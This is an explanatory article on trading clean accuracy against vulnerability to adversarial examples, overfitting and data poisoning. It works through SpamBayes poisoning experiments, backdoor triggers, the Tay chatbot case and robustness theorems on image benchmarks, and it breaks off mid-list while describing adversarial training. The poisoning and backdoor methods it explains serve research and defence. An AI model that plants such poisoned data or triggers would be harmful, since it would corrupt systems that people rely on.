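# Trading performance against vulnerability to adversarial examples, overfitting and data poisoning in model design

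## The three vulnerabilities and what a trade-off means

Adversarial examples, overfitting and data poisoning can each cause a machine-learning model that does well in ordinary tests to fail when people rely on it. An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a trained model get it wrong. Overfitting means learning accidental patterns in the training data that do not hold for new data. Data poisoning means planting or altering training examples to change what the model learns. Designers can reduce all three, but the remedies often reduce accuracy or usefulness, or require more computing power, and some choices that make a model more accurate also make it easier to attack. People use the word "trade-off" when discussing both how large these drawbacks are and whether anyone could avoid them.

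### How a spam filter learns

Most of the research concerns classifiers, programs that sort inputs into a fixed set of classes. A spam filter, for example, labels each email spam or ham (legitimate mail). The designer collects a training set of labeled messages, and a learning algorithm finds which features go with which label, so nobody has to write the rules by hand.

SpamBayes, a filter that people had downloaded more than 700,000 times by 2008, is simple enough to follow all the way through. In that year Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, set out its arithmetic before attacking it. For each word, the filter finds the share of spam messages that contain it and the share of ham messages that contain it. The word's raw score is

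score = (share of spam) / (share of spam + share of ham)

So a word that occurs in 20% of spam and 1% of ham scores 0.20/0.21, or about 0.95. For a new message, the filter combines the scores of up to 150 of the most telling words into one number between 0 and 1. By default, it labels the message spam if that number is above 0.9, ham if it is 0.15 or lower, and "unsure" otherwise.

Testers need to try such a filter on messages it was not trained on, because a program that had memorised its training set would score perfectly on that set and might be useless on new mail. Nelson and colleagues split their collection into ten parts, trained on nine, tested on the tenth, and repeated this until they had tested on every part. A model's clean accuracy is the share of ordinary, unaltered test inputs it gets right.

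### Who causes the failure, and when

Attackers use adversarial examples after training, when the filter is fixed, by editing the message it is about to judge. A spammer might swap incriminating words for synonyms, or pad the message with words common in office mail. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a report on terminology from the US standards agency NIST, calls this attack "evasion" and traces work on it to 2004 for spam filters and to 2013 for deep neural networks that classify images. The change to an image can be too small for a person to notice, but real attackers often use simpler methods. In one case from the report, researchers looked through 4,600 samples that a commercial detector of phishing pages had marked uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples, made with simple techniques such as cropping, masking and blurring.

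In data poisoning, the attacker manipulates the examples used to train the filter. This is easy to do to a spam filter, because an organisation may retrain it every week on the mail it has received, and anyone can send the organisation mail.

Overfitting also arises in training, but unintentionally. If a new colleague's surname occurs only once in the training set, in a spam message, its raw score is 1, the highest possible, because of a coincidence. SpamBayes guards against this by combining the raw score with a neutral one, giving the raw score more weight as more messages contain the word. If the neutral score is 0.5 and has the weight of one message (illustrative figures), the surname scores 0.75. A word found in ten spam messages and no ham scores 0.95.

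Overfitting is a weakness rather than an attack, and Vassilev and colleagues exclude failures without an adversary from their report. It belongs with the other two vulnerabilities here because overfitting and poisoning both work through the influence that a few training examples have on the finished model. A filter that learns too much from one message will do so whether the message arrived by accident or by design. Wrong labels in the training data are called label noise in either case.

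The remedy also makes the filter slower to catch real spam. If the neutral score has the weight of ten messages instead of one, a single stray or planted message can push a new word's score no higher than 0.55, but a genuine spam word seen ten times reaches only 0.75.

### Three aims of poisoning

A test on held-out messages will usually expose overfitting. It won't expose a weakness to adversarial examples, because nobody has altered the test messages. Whether it exposes poisoning depends on the poisoner's goal. The survey *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes indiscriminate, targeted and backdoor poisoning.

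Indiscriminate poisoning lowers a model's overall accuracy. Nelson and colleagues added spam containing tens of thousands of ordinary words to a filter's training set, so the filter learned to associate those words with spam. The attack messages were correctly labeled as spam. When they made up 1% of the training set (101 messages added to 10,000), the version built from words common in internet newsgroups made the filter misclassify 36% of legitimate mail. The 1% figure makes the attack look somewhat more efficient than it was, because the messages were enormous. At 2% of the training set, they contained more than six times as many words as all the original mail combined.

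Targeted poisoning aims to make a model misclassify specific inputs. A contractor could try to hide a rival's bid from a customer by sending the customer spam full of the rival's company, product and staff names, so that the customer's spam filter learns to block the bid. In the experiment, 300 attack messages against an inbox of 5,000 changed the classification of 60% of the target emails, even though the attacker had guessed only 30% of the words in them. The 60% figure is rough because there were only 20 targets. Overall accuracy is a poor way to detect this kind of attack. Nelson and colleagues tried a defence that discards any training message that noticeably worsens the filter's results on a small validation set. It caught every indiscriminate attack message but could not tell the targeted ones from ordinary spam.

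A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a mark chosen by the attacker, called the trigger. For example, a spammer could get messages containing an odd phrase into the training set labelled as ham, and later put the phrase into spam. Nelson and colleagues ruled this out by assuming that the attacker's mail always enters training as spam, but noted that mail labelled as ham could allow stronger attacks. According to Vassilev and colleagues, backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that require control of both the training data and the input at the time of use. Clean accuracy can be high even if the model has a backdoor, as long as no test message contains the trigger, so researchers also report the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts in which the attacker gets the intended output.

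Poisoning also happens outside the laboratory. One example Cinà and colleagues give is Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which was meant to learn language from its users and learned offensive statements from them.

### Clean risk and robust risk

Two formulas make the comparison between accuracy and resistance to adversarial examples exact. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, gives both in several forms. Write f for the model, x for an input and y for its correct label. The loss is a number that grows with the badness of an answer, and E stands for the average over the inputs that the model will meet. Clean risk is the expected loss on unaltered inputs:

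R(f) = E[ loss(f(x), y) ]

Robust risk is the expected worst loss that an attacker can cause by replacing x with some x′ no further away than ε:

R(f, ε) = E[ max loss(f(x′), y), over all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε ]

The limit ε is the perturbation budget, and ‖x′ − x‖ is the distance between the altered input and the original. In the simplest case, the loss is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. Clean risk is then the share of inputs that the model gets wrong, or 1 minus clean accuracy, and robust accuracy, which is 1 minus robust risk, is the share that the model gets right under every alteration within the budget. Suppose a filter gets 96 of 100 test messages right, and an attacker who may add five words to each can flip 41 of those 96. Clean accuracy is 96% and robust accuracy is 55%. Robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy, because the attacker can always leave an input unchanged.

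A robust accuracy is meaningless without the distance used to measure the attacker's changes and the budget that limits them. Stating both makes the attacker's power explicit, so that two laboratories can test the same thing. For images, researchers mostly use two distances. The ℓ∞ distance is the largest change to any single colour value. An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 lets the attacker change every colour value in the picture at once, each by at most 8 steps on a scale from 0 to 255. The ℓ2 distance is ordinary straight-line distance, with each colour value as one coordinate. Zhao cautions that neither distance perfectly models what people perceive as a small change.

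The maximum in the second formula is also hard to compute. Testers search for damaging alterations but can miss some, so measured robust accuracy may be too high but not too low (sampling error aside). *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) uses results from AutoAttack, a widely accepted set of four attacks, which reduces the possible overestimate but does not rule it out. Only a certificate, a proof that no attack up to a stated size can change a prediction, avoids overestimating robustness, though it may underestimate it. Adversarial training, the most widely studied defence, tries to minimise robust risk directly.

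The other two vulnerabilities need different measures. Overfitting is usually measured by the gap between a model's error on its training set and its error on new data. For poisoning, Zhao describes a training set in which a fraction α of the examples can be arbitrarily bad. Vulnerability to poisoning can then be measured by how fast clean risk, or the attack success rate, rises with α.

Most of the measurements come from three sets of labelled images. CIFAR-10, which Krizhevsky created with Vinod Nair and Geoffrey Hinton, has 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, with 10,000 of the images kept for testing. CIFAR-100 has the same number of training images, 50,000, but divides them into 100 classes, so each class has far fewer examples, according to TIB's catalogue entry *CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100* (2024). ImageNet has more than 1.2 million images in 1,000 classes, according to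 *Deep Convolutional Neural Networks for Computer-Aided Detection* (2016). The benchmark results that Bunzel compares use an ℓ∞ perturbation budget of 8/255 on both CIFAR sets and 4/255 on ImageNet.

### The frontier

Here are four invented models, tested on the same images with the same budget.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 2% |
| B | 91% | 48% |
| C | 86% | 57% |
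| D | 84% | 50% |

Model C beats D on both measures, so on these measures nobody has a reason to choose D. Among A, B and C, every gain on one measure comes with a loss on the other. These three form the frontier, the set of designs that cannot be improved on one measure without loss on another. (Economists and engineers call it the Pareto front.)

A designer can't tell from the table alone which of the three models to pick. Vassilev and colleagues write that in most cases there is no mathematically best trade-off, and that organisations may have to decide which property matters more for the use at hand. A standard model like A, trained only for clean accuracy, may be fine for sorting holiday photographs but a poor choice for checking identities. Whether a new defence is progress also depends on the use. If it turns B into C, robust accuracy rises by nine points but clean accuracy falls by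 five.

The designer of D faces no trade-off yet, because switching to C improves both clean and robust accuracy. The frontier also depends on which models are compared. If someone trains a model E with 92% clean and 60% robust accuracy, B and C both drop off the frontier. The original frontier would then turn out to have described only the four models compared, rather than a general law about accuracy and robustness.

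### What "trade-off" can mean

No model in the table has both 95% clean and 57% robust accuracy, and explanations for this vary. Vassilev and colleagues describe "an inherent trade-off between robustness and accuracy" in one place, but elsewhere say only that it "may not be possible" to maximise both. These are two of at least three claims, of different strength, that people make about the trade-off.

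The strongest reading is that no model could have both. The obstacle would then lie in the task itself, and any function from inputs to labels would have to give up something on one measure. Only a mathematical argument about how the data are distributed can establish this, and the argument then holds for data of that kind and for that budget. Zhao describes invented distributions for which it is true. For tiny changes to photographs, there is reason to doubt it because people still recognise the altered picture, which suggests that a good classifier exists, even if no machine has yet learned it.

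A weaker claim is that such a model exists but the available data isn't enough to learn it. With too few examples, many models may fit the data equally well, leaving no way to identify the robust one. If so, more data should move the frontier, so adding data can test this claim but not the claim that no such model can exist.

The weakest claim is that no known method achieves both. It describes only current methods, so one good new model could overturn it. The evidence for it is strong. Bunzel compared 184 defended image classifiers with standard models of the same or a closely related architecture, and found only two cases in which the defended model had higher clean accuracy, by 0.40 and 0.39 percentage points. The 0.40-point lead disappears when only exact architecture matches are counted. The 0.39-point lead is on ImageNet, where many of the standard models' figures come from original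 training recipes rather than later, improved ones, so it may partly reflect a weak baseline. Every defended model was less accurate than the best standard model of any architecture, by at least 3.76 points. However, the defended models date from 2018 to 2024, and no number of failed attempts can show that success is impossible, or even that the training sets were too small.

Computing power complicates this division. Zhao reports learning problems in which a robust classifier exists and the data suffice to identify it, yet no algorithm of a certain broad type (one that works from averages over the data and never inspects single examples) can find it in reasonable time. A designer whose model falls short on robust accuracy would want to know which obstacle is responsible, because more data, more computing power and a better algorithm are different remedies, and none of them will help if the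 obstacle lies in the task itself.

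## Whether an accurate model must be open to adversarial examples

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a classification task and proved that no classifier could be both very accurate and robust on it. Much of the later argument is about whether real photographs resemble that task.

### A task in which accuracy and robustness conflict

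Every input in the task has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and two kinds of features. The first feature is reliable. It equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. If p is 0.95, a classifier that copies the first feature has a clean accuracy of 95%.

The other d features are weak. Each is drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, centred on η times the label, where η is small. Suppose, for illustration, that there are 10,000 weak features and η is 0.03. Each feature has the correct sign only about 51% of the time. But their average has a standard deviation of 0.01, so its centre is three standard deviations from zero and it has the correct sign about 99.9% of the time. A standard model will therefore rely on the average, which is almost five percentage points more accurate than the first feature.

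An attacker who may change every feature by up to 2η, here 0.06, can shift each weak feature by that amount away from the true label, which moves its centre from η times the label to minus η times the label. The average then has the wrong sign about 99.9% of the time. The first feature is either +1 or −1, and a shift of 0.06 can't turn one into the other, so the classifier that copies it still gets 95% right.

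Could a cleverer classifier combine the two kinds of features and do well on both measures? Tsipras and colleagues proved that it could not. If a classifier's clean accuracy is at least 1 − δ, then against an attacker with a budget of 2η or more

robust accuracy ≤ δ × p / (1 − p)

With p = 0.95 and δ = 0.01, the cap is 0.01 × 0.95/0.05, or 19%.

Counting cases among 1,000 ordinary inputs shows why. The first feature is right in 950 of them and wrong in 50. When the attacker alters one of the 950, its first feature still shows the true label, but its weak features point the other way. This makes it statistically identical to one of the 50, an ordinary input of the opposite class whose first feature is wrong. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy makes at most 10 mistakes in 1,000. Even if all 10 fall among the 50, it gets the other 40 right by following the weak features over the first. It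 must then do the same on four fifths of the 950 altered inputs, where following the weak features is a mistake, so it gets only 190 of them right. The attacker also alters the original 50, and every feature in those now points to the wrong label, so the classifier gets none of them right and is correct on at most 190 of the 1,000.

The same arithmetic gives the cap at other levels of clean accuracy.

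| Clean accuracy of at least | Robust accuracy of at most |
|---|---|
| 99% | 19% |
| 98% | 38% |
| 97% | 57% |
| 96% | 76% |
| 95% | 95% |

Lowering clean accuracy from 99% to 95% raises the cap on robust accuracy by 76 percentage points. More data would not improve this tradeoff, because the proof covers every possible classifier, including the best one that someone with complete knowledge of the task could build.

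Tsipras and colleagues looked for the same mechanism in MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits. They trained linear classifiers to tell a 5 from a 7. The standard classifier gave some weight even to pixels that were barely correlated with the label. A second classifier, trained adversarially on the worst altered version of each image, gave no weight to pixels below a certain correlation. Ordinary training on only the most correlated pixels produced a classifier that was more robust than the adversarially trained one. As they added less correlated pixels, accuracy on unaltered images rose and robustness fell. The mechanism therefore occurs in real images, at least for a linear model and two digits.

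### When no accurate predictor is smooth

Bahmani (2024), in *A Fundamental Accuracy–Robustness Trade-off in Regression and Classification*, gave a more general condition: if no nearly optimal predictor is smooth, then robustness costs accuracy. A smooth predictor is one whose output changes little when its input changes little. For a classifier that is simply right or wrong, the inequality behind this reads

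clean error + robust error ≥ share of inputs whose predicted class an attacker can change

If the attacker can get two different answers for an input that has one label, at least one of the answers is wrong, so in this simple case the inequality holds almost by definition. Robust error alone is at least as large as the right-hand side, since the attacker can choose whichever answer is wrong. Bahmani proves similar bounds for losses that measure how wrong an answer is, such as squared error, where the result is less obvious.

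Uncertain labels set a second lower limit. If two independent labels for the same input would disagree 4% of the time, clean error and robust error must add up to at least 4%, however smooth the predictor is.

Whether this result applies to a given task depends mostly on whether the task meets the condition. The task with one reliable and many weak features does. Copying the reliable feature is smooth but errs 5% of the time, while averaging the weak ones errs about 0.1% of the time but lets an attacker change nearly every answer. Bahmani also analyzes linear regression, in which the model predicts a number from a weighted sum of features. If the d features are uncorrelated and equally variable, and the noise is a fixed fraction of the signal, nobody can guarantee robustness to ℓ∞ changes much larger than 1/√d. The attack in Tsipras and colleagues uses changes of the same order, because they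 set η in proportion to 1/√d. With more features, an attacker can do the same damage with a smaller change to each.

Photographs don't fit the example, since neighbouring pixels tend to be alike. Researchers have tried to determine by measurement whether a smooth and accurate classifier exists for photographs.

### How far apart the classes lie

If every picture of a cat differs from every picture of a dog by more than an attacker can change, the attacker can't turn a picture from one class into a picture from the other. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured these differences in four datasets. For each training and test image, they found the closest training image with a different label, using the ℓ∞ distance. The datasets included SVHN, which consists of photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet, a subset of ImageNet with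 broader classes. Colour values run from 0 to 1, and an attacker is usually allowed to change each value by up to 8/255, or about 0.031.

| Dataset | Smallest distance, test to training | Smallest distance, training to training | Twice the usual budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.062 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.062 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.010 |
| MNIST | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.200 |

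The smallest distance must be more than twice the budget, because an attacker could move two images towards each other, each by the full budget. All four datasets meet this condition. For SVHN and Restricted ImageNet, the figures exclude a few duplicates with conflicting labels and very noisy images.

Yang and colleagues then proved that when classes are separated in this way, a classifier can be both perfectly accurate and robust to small changes. If the smallest distance between classes is 2r, the classifier can assign each input to the class with the nearest member. An unaltered cat picture is at distance 0 from the cats and at least 2r from everything else. After a change smaller than r, it is still less than r from the cats and more than r from everything else, so the classifier still labels it a cat. The scores behind this classifier also change gradually with the input, so the condition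 in Bahmani's theorem does not hold for separated classes. Yang and colleagues concluded that the conflict between robustness and accuracy is not intrinsic to image classification. The proof does not apply to the task of Tsipras and colleagues, because the bell curves in that task extend indefinitely and so its two classes overlap.

Yang and colleagues measured separation in samples, while the proof requires it between all the images that could ever turn up, a gap they partly acknowledge. A sample from the overlapping task would also pass their test. Suppose we draw 50,000 examples with 10,000 weak features each, as in the illustration above. Any two examples of opposite classes will almost certainly differ by more than 4 in at least one feature, over 30 times the 0.12 that the test requires, because random points with thousands of coordinates are nearly always far apart on this measure.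 So a classifier that is perfect and robust on that sample exists, even though the theorem rules out one that is both accurate and robust on new examples. The measurements remove one possible obstacle, but they can't establish that a robust and accurate classifier for new photographs exists.

People are better evidence that an accurate model can resist adversarial examples, because they still recognise the altered pictures. Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues make this argument in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020). Tsipras and colleagues had anticipated it, replying that people make more mistakes than the best models on some benchmarks, possibly because the models use fragile features that people ignore. If so, a person resembles the classifier that copies the first feature, which shows that 95% on both measures is possible but does not show that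 99% is. Researchers still dispute whether the last few points of accuracy on photographs come from features that a tiny change can reverse, and neither human vision nor the distances between images can settle that.

### Whether there is enough data

Even if a robust classifier exists, learning it can take many more examples than learning one that is accurate only on clean inputs. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved this in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*.

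Their main task has two classes, each a round cloud of points in d dimensions, with one centred on a point θ and the other on −θ. The coordinates of θ are about 1 in size, and the noise in each coordinate has a standard deviation σ of about d^(1/4) (up to a constant), so with 10,000 features the noise is about ten times as large as the signal. A single labelled example is still enough for 99% clean accuracy. The learner uses the example as a template and scores each new input by how well it matches, which works because the 10,000 coordinates are informative together even though each is nearly worthless alone.

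The attacker exploits the noise in the template. A rough calculation shows how much data it takes to prevent this.

1. With n examples, the learner averages them, and the noise in each coordinate of the template falls to about σ/√n.
2. The attacker moves every coordinate of the input by ε in the direction that worsens the match. While noise dominates the template, this lowers the score by about ε × d × σ/√n.
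3. The real signal adds about d to the score.
4. The signal wins once n is larger than about ε²σ², which is ε²√d.

Schmidt and colleagues proved that this number is enough, up to a constant. They also proved that with fewer than about ε²√d / log d examples, no learning algorithm can do much better than random guessing against the attacker. Doubling the budget therefore quadruples the data needed, and 100 times as many features multiplies it by ten. For very small budgets, below about d^(−1/4)/4, one example is still enough.

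With enough examples, the averaged template in this task is both accurate and robust, so robustness requires more data but no loss of clean accuracy. How much more data depends on the kind of data. In a second task, every feature is exactly +1 or −1, so the classifier can undo any change smaller than 1 by rounding each altered feature to the nearer value. One example is then enough for robust accuracy as well as clean accuracy. Pixels in MNIST images are nearly all black or white, and adding a rounding step to a network greatly reduced the number of MNIST examples it needed for robust accuracy. The same step made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

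Their experiments on photographs agree with the theory. On SVHN, which has more than 600,000 training images, clean accuracy levelled off well before robust accuracy did as they added data. On CIFAR-10, an adversarially trained network correctly classified almost the whole training set under attack but only 47% of test images, a form of overfitting that a test on unaltered images would largely fail to detect.

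Yang and colleagues found a similar gap, with 93% robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training images and 44% on the test images. They tried dropout, a common remedy for overfitting that randomly switches off parts of a network during training. On SVHN, they added it to TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that penalises changes in the model's answer within the budget. Robust accuracy rose from 54% to 62% and clean accuracy from 92% to 94%, so the version without dropout had not been on the frontier. On CIFAR-10, adding dropout to ordinary adversarial training raised clean accuracy by 1.7 points but lowered robust accuracy by 0.4.

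### How a lack of data can lower clean accuracy

The cloud example explains why robust accuracy lags, but not why a defence would make a model worse on unaltered inputs. Raghunathan and colleagues found a way this can happen even when a perfect predictor exists, the learner can represent it, and every training label is correct.

In a version of their simplest example with numbers filled in, the correct answer is the sum of the first and third features, and the second feature is irrelevant, so the true weights are (1, 0, 1). The learner sees one example, the input (0, 0, 1) with the answer 1. Many sets of weights fit it, and the learner picks the smallest, (0, 0, 1). It then sees a second correctly labelled example, the input (1, 1, 0) with the answer 1. The smallest weights that fit both are (½, ½, 1), which brings the first weight closer to its true value but moves the second further away.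 The average squared error therefore rises if the second feature varies much more than the first in ordinary data. If the first has variance 1 and the second has variance 9, the error rises from 1 to 2.5.

Adversarial training also adds correctly labelled examples, which are altered copies of the originals, and these can have the same side effect. The harm disappears once there are enough examples to determine all the weights. If this explanation is right, the loss of clean accuracy should shrink as the training set grows, and Raghunathan and colleagues observed this on CIFAR-10.

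Tsipras and colleagues had reported an apparently opposite pattern. In their experiments, adversarial training improved clean accuracy when examples were scarce, particularly on MNIST, but the robust models fell behind as the training set grew. Both patterns could be parts of one curve. According to Raghunathan and colleagues, Min and colleagues proved in 2020 that, for a weak enough attacker, the gap in clean accuracy first grows with the amount of data and then shrinks to nothing. Min and colleagues checked this only in simulations, so this explanation is plausible but not established for photographs.

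A more direct test is to supply more data and see whether the trade-off between accuracy and robustness shrinks. Labelled photographs are expensive, so Raghunathan and colleagues used robust self-training, a method others had recently proposed. It trains a standard model, uses that model to label many unlabelled images, and then trains a new model adversarially on all the images. For linear regression without noise, and with unlimited unlabelled inputs, they proved that this removes the trade-off, because the new model's clean error is no higher than the standard model's and its robust error equals its clean error.

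On CIFAR-10, with 500,000 extra images and a budget of 8/255, the conflict became smaller but did not go away.

| Training method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Adversarial | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| Standard, with extra images | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| Adversarial, with extra images | 91.8% | 58.5% |

The extra images improved both the clean and robust accuracy of the adversarially trained model. They also cut its shortfall in clean accuracy, relative to a standard model trained on the same data, from 7.9 points to 4.6. The robust accuracies may be somewhat too high, because they come from a single 20-step attack rather than the AutoAttack set of attacks. Still, the improvement in both makes it unlikely that the task itself limits models to the tradeoff that ordinary adversarial training achieves.

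The conflict also depends on what the attacker can do. Raghunathan and colleagues tested an attacker who could rotate each image by up to 30 degrees and shift it by about 10% of its size. Training against the worst of ten such changes raised robust accuracy from 0.2% to 73.9% and clean accuracy from 94.6% to 95.0%. Learning to ignore rotations apparently helps with ordinary images too.

### Whether a practical network is large enough

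The classifier in the proof by Yang and colleagues compares each input with every possible member of every class. A neural network has to approximate this comparison with a limited number of weights. Li, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult*, asked how many weights it needs.

To classify a training set of N examples robustly, a network needs only about N × d weights, ignoring logarithmic factors, where d is the input dimension. To be robust on new inputs, it may need a number of weights that grows exponentially with d. This holds even when the classes are well separated, when a linear boundary divides them (which makes clean accuracy easy), and when the attacker can change inputs only slightly. The result also covers many kinds of model besides neural networks. Li and colleagues conjecture that this limit, rather than a defect in current training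 algorithms, explains why robust accuracy is so much lower on test images than on training images.

CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 colour values, and if a robust network's size had to be exponential in 3,072, it could never be built. But real images probably vary in fewer than 3,072 independent ways. If they vary in only k ways, the size needed is exponential in k instead, so the theorem's practical meaning depends heavily on k. The actual constants are unknown, but if the formula were simply 2^k, a network would need about a million weights for k = 20 and about a million billion for k = 50.

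Bounds like this describe the hardest arrangements of classes, and separated classes don't always require a huge network. For example, two compact clusters far apart meet all the conditions, and a single straight boundary classifies them robustly. In a warm-up theorem, Li and colleagues assume only that the classes are separated, and find that even clean accuracy can then require an exponentially large network, which they note is quite different from what people observe in practice. Real images must therefore have some helpful structure that the warm-up theorem leaves out, and they may have more than the main theorem allows for.

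The poor robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 test images fits both explanations, too little data and too small a network. The experiment with extra images helps to separate them. Raghunathan and colleagues used the same type and size of network throughout, and robust accuracy still rose by almost 13 points. A shortage of weights can't have been what held the first model at 45.8%, although it might explain part of what was still missing afterwards. (Whether a model needs more weights simply to fit its training data smoothly is a related question, and belongs with overfitting.)

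### What counts as the right answer after a change

All of these results use a definition of robust accuracy in which the altered input keeps the label of the original. Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022) argue in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* that this definition creates some of the conflict.

Suppose a classifier labels a thermometer reading as "above" or "below" freezing, and an attacker may change the reading by up to 1 °C. The attacker changes a reading of 0.5 °C to −0.3 °C, and the classifier correctly answers "below". The usual definition of robustness counts this as an error because the original reading had the label "above". To avoid such errors, a model has to respond less to temperature than it should, and training for robustness pushes it that way. Pang and colleagues describe the paradox that, under the usual definition, a model that gives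 the true probability of every label at every point isn't the most robust model possible.

One proposed measure, self-consistent robust error (SCORE), compares the model's answer at the altered input with the truth at that same input. A model that matches the truth everywhere then has the lowest possible robust error, so accuracy and robustness no longer conflict. In a demonstration with a single input feature and 60,000 training examples, a small network trained on the usual measure learned the wrong probabilities, while one trained on SCORE came very close to the true ones.

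Nobody can compute SCORE directly on real images, because the true probabilities at an altered input are unknown. Pang and colleagues proved that, for suitable measures of distance, SCORE differs from the usual robust error by at most a constant C, the average of the largest change in the true probabilities within the budget. A designer can therefore reduce the usual error as a stand-in, but should not push it below C. In a similar demonstration, C was about 0.12, and SCORE began to get worse once training pushed the usual error below that. Their method reached the top ranks of RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust image classifiers, but it also used a million computer-generated training images, so the ranking alone doesn't show how much the new definition contributed.

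The argument is strong against the task invented by Tsipras and colleagues. After the attacker's shift, a typical input looks like a member of the opposite class. With the illustrative figures above, someone who knew the task perfectly would put the odds at more than three million to one against the original label, even after allowing for the first feature. By SCORE's standard, the accurate classifier is right to change its answer, so accuracy and robustness no longer conflict.

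For photographs, though, the usual definition seems reasonable when the budget is small. What people see decides the label, so a picture of a cat keeps its label after an invisible change, whatever the dataset's statistics suggest. The redefinition can then explain only the part of the conflict that comes from images whose true label is uncertain or changes within the budget. Such images should be rare at 8/255 if the classes are as far apart as Yang and colleagues' measurements suggest.

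Larger budgets may let an attacker change an image's true class. Tsipras and colleagues acknowledge this possibility in their own CIFAR-10 experiments, where they altered images by up to 0.125, about four times the usual budget, to produce visible changes. The two closest CIFAR-10 training images with different labels are 0.212 apart, so an attacker with a budget of 0.125 could turn both into the same picture, and any classifier would then get one of them wrong. Raghunathan and colleagues report that Min and colleagues proved that a conflict of this kind persists even with infinite data. Low robust accuracy at such a budget may therefore be due to the attacker changing the right answer, so it is weak evidence about the model.

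Dropping the label from the definition would make it too weak. *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (2024) points out that a classifier that always gives the same answer is consistent under attack, but with ten equally common classes it would be right only 10% of the time. A useful definition has to require correct answers at least on the unaltered inputs.

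### An experiment with constant pixels

Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric Probe of the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-off*, raised a model's clean accuracy to see what happened to its robustness. They spread out the pixels of each CIFAR-10 image on a larger grid and filled the gaps with pixels of a constant value, such as 0. In the main experiment, the grid was five times as wide and high as the image, so 96% of its pixels were filler. The filler contains no information about the image, but clean accuracy rose from 90.47% to 95.63% with the same type of network. Bai and colleagues argue that accuracy rose because the constant pixels made training easier by reducing the number of equivalent ways to set the network's weights.

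Under five attacks with a budget of 8/255, average robust accuracy fell from 0.06% to 0.00%. Bai and colleagues describe this as trading robustness for accuracy, but the original model had almost no robustness to lose. A smaller budget, at which the original model still got some inputs right, would have been a better test. The attacker could also alter 25 times as many pixels in the expanded images, so the comparison was not really equal.

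Bai and colleagues then reset the filler pixels in the altered images to their constant value and ran the network on the images again. Average accuracy recovered to 81.87%, so most of the lost accuracy had come from changes to pixels that never varied in training. Ordinary training does not limit a network's sensitivity to changes that are absent from the training data, and this network had become extremely sensitive to changes in the filler pixels.

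The attacker didn't know about the reset, so the recovered figure isn't a robust accuracy in the usual sense. An attacker who did would spend the whole budget on the original pixels, and there are signs that this would work. With a grid only twice as wide and high, clean accuracy was still 95.13%, but accuracy under attack was only 0.02% even after the filler was reset. Bai and colleagues think this depends on how the spacing of the filler lines up with the steps in which the network's first layer scans the image, and their tests with other spacings fit that explanation. But the result also means that the network isn't reliably stable against changes to the original pixels, so the filler can't be the only source of its weakness.

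### Which claim each result supports

Among these results, only Tsipras and colleagues prove outright that no model could have both high clean accuracy and high robust accuracy, and their proof covers a task they invented, at budgets of 2η or more. Bahmani extends the claim to any task in which no nearly optimal predictor is smooth, but leaves open which real tasks those are. Measurements by Yang and colleagues are evidence against the claim for common image benchmarks at the usual budgets, though weaker evidence than their conclusion suggests. Pang and colleagues also weaken the claim by showing that some of the apparent impossibility comes from marking correct answers as errors.

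Support is stronger for the claim that a good model exists but there is too little data to find it. Schmidt and colleagues proved this for robust accuracy in a simple task, and Raghunathan and colleagues showed how too little data can also reduce clean accuracy. The claim also has the best support from an experiment on photographs, in which extra unlabelled images improved robust and clean accuracy together.

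Li and colleagues describe a case between these two claims, in which a robust classifier exists but no network of practical size can represent it, and more data would not help. They prove this for some separated classes, but nobody has shown that classes of photographs are among them.

The experiment by Bai and colleagues shows that one way of raising clean accuracy leaves an already vulnerable model open to adversarial examples. This supports only the weakest claim, that current methods don't achieve both accuracy and robustness, and adds little to it.

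None of these results explains why the two CIFAR-10 models still differed by 4.6 points in clean accuracy after both had trained on 500,000 extra images. More data or a larger network might close the rest of the gap. If neither does, the most likely remaining explanation is the one Tsipras and colleagues gave in 2018, that the last few points of accuracy depend on features an attacker can reverse.

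## Adversarial training and what it costs in accuracy

The 4.6-point gap that Raghunathan and colleagues could not close is only one measurement of how much adversarial training reduces accuracy. Other defended models have lost much more, and a few have lost less. The loss depends on how designers tune the training and which standard model they compare the result with.

### An inner search and an outer update

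Adversarial training adjusts a network's weights to minimise the robust risk, which is the average across images of the worst loss an attacker can cause. Each round therefore consists of an inner search for the worst change to each image and an outer update of the weights.

A tiny linear model shows what the search looks for. Suppose the model scores a two-pixel image as 3a − 2b and answers "cat" when the score is above zero. An attacker who may change each pixel by 0.1 does the most damage by lowering a and raising b, each by the full 0.1, which cuts the score by 0.5. Only the direction of each pixel's influence matters here, because every pixel can move equally far. In a deep network, a pixel's influence changes as the image changes, so one big jump can miss the worst point. Designers use several small steps instead, a procedure called projected gradient descent (PGD). Bartoldson, Diffenderfer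 and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, follow the usual recipe for CIFAR-10:

1. Add a random change to the image, within the budget of 8/255.
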